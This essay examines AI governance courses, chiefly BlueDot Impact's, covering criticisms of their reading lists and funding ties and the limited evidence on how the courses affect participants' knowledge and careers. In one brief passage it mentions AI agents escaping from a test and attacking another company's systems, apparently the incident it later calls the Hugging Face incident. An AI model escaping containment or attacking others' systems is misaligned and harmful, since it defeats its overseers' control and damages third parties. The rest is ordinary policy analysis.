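A risk score can flag innocent people in one group four times as often as those in another. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, whose paper Stanford assigns, proved that when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect risk score cannot meet several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. More testing will not remove the conflict, so somebody has to choose which definition matters most. Regulators of frontier AI face the same kind of choice when they decide how many harmless biology questions a model may refuse in order to block one dangerous answer.

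Harvard Kennedy School takes a similar approach in DPI-685, an introductory course with no prerequisites. The course covers privacy and fairness harms as well as AGI, automated research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also covers labour markets and national security, and teaches evaluations as a governance tool. Both universities seem to think students can study catastrophic risk and present harms together.

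### The case that safety education narrows policy

Critics think the omissions follow from how the field grew. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. The paper covers online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. As members of the community move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they bring its moral commitments and claims about the future.

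In 2023 the alignment community wrote most of the core readings for BlueDot's courses, chose the reading list, trained the facilitators and gave the career advice in the final week. Participants could finish believing that everyone who had thought seriously about AI governance broadly agreed on which problems were largest.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, raised a related objection in "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023). They argue that technical methods alone cannot make AI safe, because harm also depends on the people and institutions around a system, and they want a wider range of people to help decide what safety means. Their point about technical methods applies more to alignment courses than to governance courses, which exist because their organisers also doubt that technical work is enough. Their call for wider participation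 applies to both. For example, AI researchers and security analysts could write an excellent plan for protecting model weights without asking workers or patients which harms they face.

More recently, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the safety research literature in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems. They warn that tying safety closely to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach it differently, and may make people who doubt the extreme scenarios resist safety measures of any kind. If they are right, the courses could lose allies they need. For example, an engineer who wants hospital software to fail safely might support independent audits but not apply to a course about superintelligence.

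In 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told him that this funding network was drawing Washington's attention away from present harms and towards licensing rules that might help leading companies. BlueDot's courses are connected to the network too, since BlueDot lists both Horizon and Coefficient Giving among the places where its alumni work.

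There is better evidence that funders influenced the field as a whole than that they influenced the choice of any single reading. Grants helped create many of the organisations whose papers the courses assign. Funders can also choose which questions researchers work on. Open Philanthropy, for example, invited proposals for research on capability evaluations because if-then commitments and similar policies depend on them. A course designer is therefore likely to find many good texts on evaluations and fewer that connect frontier AI with trade unions. There is no public evidence that a donor told BlueDot what to assign, and a donor would have little need to if the organisers already agreed about what mattered.

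The word "speculative" has become less accurate since the critics began using it. AI agents have escaped from a test and attacked another company's systems, and governments now write laws about such events. It is still fair to call human extinction speculative, and a course that keeps its strongest claims in the background should expect objections. But the critics' best argument holds even if catastrophe is likely, because a country facing a serious risk of disaster can still need officials who know when a benefits system is wrongly cutting people off.

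### Time, neglect and shared tools

Course organisers can reply that they have very little time. The Stanford session on labour and competition lists about 271 pages, plus an index of economic data. Those pages would take about nine hours to read at 30 pages an hour, while the core reading for BlueDot's entire 2023 course takes less than 12 hours. The BlueDot course could not match Stanford's coverage without becoming a different kind of course or giving each subject only a few minutes.

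This is a better excuse for covering the subject briefly than for leaving it out. In 2023, BlueDot found time for five readings and videos on how machine learning works. One 15-minute article on automated welfare decisions would have shown participants that AI governance already had a history of failures, investigations and court cases to learn from.

The organisers can also argue that catastrophic risks are neglected. In 2021, universities had been teaching privacy and discrimination law for decades, but someone worried about an AI takeover had almost nowhere to study the policy questions. That was a strong reason to specialise, but it has weakened now that Stanford and Harvard teach the same risks in general courses. Work on these risks is also better funded. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Frontier risks may still receive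 too little attention for their size, but many critics dispute how large they are.

The reply about shared tools is the most promising because it doesn't require anyone to change their priorities. Persily and colleagues have students design a model evaluation for deception, persuasion or fairness. For any of these topics, students must identify a risk that matters for policy, criticise the existing tests, propose better ones and explain how a regulator would use the results. Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection can also serve both groups.

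Some policy tools designed for large AI models don't work for smaller systems. A compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will miss a small program that ranks job applicants, and chip inspectors cannot help an applicant whom the program rejects. The most widely useful tools let outsiders examine a particular system and challenge its owner's account of it. BlueDot already teaches this skill with the GPT-6 Astra system card. It could give half of each group a hiring company's fairness report instead, then have the two halves compare what the companies left out.

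## What the courses are known to do to their participants

The choice of readings matters more if the courses change the people who take them. A governance course might make someone more or less worried about AI, teach them about policy, or lead them into a different job. Apparently neither BlueDot nor anyone else has published a measurement that isolates any of these effects for BlueDot's governance course. The most detailed figures come from BlueDot's alignment course and cover attendance, projects and careers.

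### Who finishes

In an essay on education, a BlueDot Impact co-founder puts the average completion rate at about 75% in one place and closer to 80% in another, compared with about 20% for large open online courses. The co-founder does not define completion. At the start of 2023, BlueDot was not tracking attendance and did not know whether participants did the reading, so any average that includes the first rounds must be partly guesswork.

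By 2024 the records were better. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, gives these figures for three rounds of the alignment course:

| | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended session 8 | Not given | 71% | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | Not given | 15% | 28% |

The definition of completion makes a large difference. On the governance course that year, BlueDot gave participants one certificate for finishing the eight weeks of study and another for submitting a project. If the alignment course used the same rule, only half of the June participants earned both.

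The rise in projects is fairly good evidence that course design affects what people do during a course. Before the June round, BlueDot had started keeping groups together for the project phase and giving participants templates and weekly goals. The rise in quality is less certain, because BlueDot also changed how it recruited the judges.

### How many people

In its review of 2023, BlueDot Impact counted over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022. In a 2025 job advert, it reported having trained about 5,000 people, including those on biosecurity courses. Its official summary still gave over 5,000 in July 2026, and an undated profile on a recruitment site gives over 7,000. By November 2026, BlueDot was claiming more than 10,000 alumni on its home page.

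The July figure may have been out of date. BlueDot may also have started counting different people, since it offers a free introduction of about two hours as well as courses of 25 to 40 hours. None of these totals shows how many people took the governance course.

### What the career figures show

BlueDot also says on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method behind this figure.

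Suppose 1,000 people graduate. The 25% figure would mean 250 people in new roles if BlueDot traced all of them, but 100 if it surveyed them and only 400 answered, and graduates with good news were probably more likely to answer. BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave their jobs to work on AI safety, and it is unclear whether living on such a grant counts as an impactful role.

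In the 2025 job advert, BlueDot said that around 1,000 of its 5,000 graduates (20%) worked in "high-impact jobs". It gave no time limit and did not indicate how many held such jobs before they applied to a course.

BlueDot's study of its 2022 alignment course is much more informative. BlueDot made 342 offers and judged from the application forms that 18 of the recipients already worked on AI safety. Two years later, it searched for the recipients online, sent out a survey, and counted 123 who worked on AI safety more or less full-time. The increase of 105 people was 31% of the recipients.

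Of the 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. Even if that is true of all 20, they make up only 6% of the 342. BlueDot says the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them. That could matter a lot, but the evidence for it is what alumni wrote in the survey.

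The field also grew quickly in those two years. ChatGPT came out, and the British government founded an institute to test AI models, so some people would have moved into AI safety without BlueDot. BlueDot received 450 applications in 2022, which leaves 108 applicants without an offer, but it did not report how many of them had entered the field by 2024. If 30% had, the course probably made little difference to how many people entered the field, while the case for the course would be much stronger if only 3% had.

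Jamie Bernardi, who ran the courses at BlueDot, concedes in a passage Thomas-Walters quotes that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". Thomas-Walters adds that a job counts as growth for the field only if nobody equally good would have filled it. To find that out, someone would have to ask employers about the other candidates, and none of the 17 programmes has published an answer.

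### Evidence from funders and employers

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, which funds BlueDot, surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents named, without prompting, the four main influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that 82 people named university groups, the most common answer, and 66 named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Only five people, or 2%, named the online AI safety course that BlueDot had taken over.

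This result probably understates the influence of the syllabus. Some university groups taught from it, and one researcher told Bergal that joining such a reading group at Harvard was fairly decisive. The survey also mainly reflects influences from 2020 to 2022, when the governance course had barely started. Bergal warns that the sampling was ad hoc and that people may have thought first of projects their funder supported. The funder surveyed people already in or close to the field, so the answers cannot show what share of course participants changed direction.

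In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, based on the views of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, BlueDot's courses came first among the programmes that several leaders recommended for gaining skills. A BlueDot certificate may therefore help job applicants, but the survey does not show whether employers value what people learn on the course or the fact that BlueDot selected them. Selection can be useful in itself, since it saves employers time.

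Better unpublished evidence may exist. In 2024 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a two-year grant of about £3.9 million to BlueDot. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research fellowship MATS, replied to Thomas-Walters that the funder had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results, and that it presumably did the same for other large grantees. If so, outsiders cannot check what it found about BlueDot.

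### Knowledge and beliefs

BlueDot has some evidence that participants learn what it teaches. Jones interviewed many people from the June 2024 alignment course, and most could recall the gist of the main techniques. Their exercises and projects also suggested that they had learned the material. But Jones describes these judgements as subjective, and the course did not test what participants already knew at the start.

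There is less evidence about the governance course's effects. In its 2023 review, BlueDot quotes a graduate who said they could now hold their own in conversations with AI governance experts. On the 2024 course page, *AI Governance Course*, an economist who moved to the British government's AI directorate calls the course the first step in that career. Both accounts may be accurate, but BlueDot chose which accounts to publish.

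Knowledge of policy would be easier to measure than beliefs or careers. BlueDot could ask participants on the first and last days how soon a developer must report an incident under California's SB 53, or what happens when a model exceeds the EU's compute threshold. Few people would happen to learn the answers in those six weeks without the course.

Jones reports that participants often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, and BlueDot planned to change the second session to make these risks clearer. So the course did not reliably persuade people, although its organisers wanted it to motivate them. It is also hard to tell whether a participant missed the argument or understood it and disagreed.

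*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports on a separate survey of 61 people connected with the course. The vast majority intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, but the survey does not show whether they were less keen to do so before the course.

### A participant who was already convinced

*Governance Course—Week 1 Reflections* is an account by someone who took Harvard's version of the governance course because they were pessimistic about technical alignment. They already knew much of the material, having taken an alignment course and a graduate course in deep learning. They skipped the assigned video on neural networks because they had already watched it several times.

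Their earlier beliefs affected how they read. When a paper on the AI triad discussed removing bias from data, they thought this mostly irrelevant because there were bigger problems to solve. They found a forecast of computing growth up to 2030 too conservative because it did not allow for AI speeding up economic growth and the demand for chips. They also thought talk of scaling to 2030 a bit misguided, since AGI might arrive sooner. They still learned some things, such as details of chip manufacturing and the idea that governments might influence AI through its energy supply.

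The writer was already worried about AI and had changed direction toward governance before the course, though some of the knowledge was new. A survey given only at the end would have found a well-informed person who was worried about AI and wanted to work on governance, without showing which of these came from the course. The writer stopped the series after one post because it was taking too much time, so there is no record of how the later weeks affected the writer.

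One account cannot show how common this is, but BlueDot recruits in a way that favours such people. In *Announcing BlueDot Impact*, the founders said they wanted to help people with useful skills and an existing interest in important problems to change careers. Most participants in the March 2024 alignment course came through referrals (Jones, 2024, *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*). BlueDot now also prefers governance applicants who will act within six months, the same period it uses for its 25% figure. Participants selected this way could produce a good placement rate even if the course taught them nothing.

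### How dropout can look like persuasion

Selection continues after a course begins, because some people leave. Suppose 140 people start, and 84 of them (60%) are convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. All 84 finish, but 20 of the other 56 drop out, perhaps because they are tired of discussing premises they do not accept. The convinced share is then 70% among those who finish, even though nobody has changed their mind.

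| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced | 84 | 84 |
| Not convinced | 56 | 36 |
| Total | 140 | 120 |
| Share convinced | 60% | 70% |

Surveys on the first and last days would show a rise of ten percentage points, even though the course had persuaded no one. The completion rate in this invented example is 86%, which is better than either of the co-founder's figures. At 75%, 35 people would leave, and if none of them were convinced, the share at the end would be:

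84 ÷ 105 = 80%

Convinced people also leave because they are busy or have found a job, which could hide a real change of mind among those who stay. BlueDot could remove this problem by comparing each finisher's first and last answers. It would still have to account for the effect of news, since someone who took the course in the summer of 2026 would probably have heard about the Hugging Face incident even without it.

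### What the final exercise could show

The 2026 course ends with a written plan. BlueDot Impact suggests that participants spend about 20 minutes on what they believe, 15 on what needs doing and 25 on what they should do themselves. In it, participants must name the one thing they would work on for the next six months and say how they would spend a $1 million grant.

In response to other prompts, participants say what they have come to believe in the past few weeks, what they believe less strongly, and whether they still favour the same strategic vision as in the third unit. A collection of these answers would show which arguments people remember and which parts of the course they think changed their minds. A reader who knew the subject could also judge whether participants understood the policies they recommended. BlueDot could use the plans to check after 30 days whether someone had made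 the promised application or phone call.

The answers would be weaker evidence that the course caused a change, because people often misremember what they used to think and those who drop out give no answers. Participants also share the document with their group and submit it to an organisation that awards grants and passes on job openings, so they have some reason to sound committed. For one prompt, they imagine that an AI catastrophe has happened by 2030 and say what they wish they had started working on. This is a good way to make them choose what to work on, but a sceptic has to accept the scenario to answer.

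BlueDot could make the exercise much more informative by asking people the same questions when they apply and six months after the course. It already asked applicants about their career plans in 2022, which let it separate the 20 from the 85.

### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed, which suggests Bernardi's "never" is too pessimistic. Application scores are rough, so people on either side of the cutoff should be similar, and a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. The main measure would be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, which researchers can often check from public profiles. BlueDot would need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to reuse their scores.

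Most of the 17 programmes are too small to do this alone, but BlueDot has thousands of participants and rejects most applicants to its governance course, so it may be large enough.

An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, objected that the best three people in a group of 15 may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that these three are never near the admission line. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a role in AI safety without help. That is plausible but untested, so the comparison would be a better guide to whether BlueDot should admit more people than to whether it should run the course.

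People BlueDot rejects can still read the syllabus online or join a local group that uses it. BlueDot estimated that there were over 100 such groups in 2023. The comparison would therefore measure only the added effect of a place in an official cohort, and could miss much of the effect of the readings. It would also cover only careers unless BlueDot asked both groups the same questions about policy and risk.
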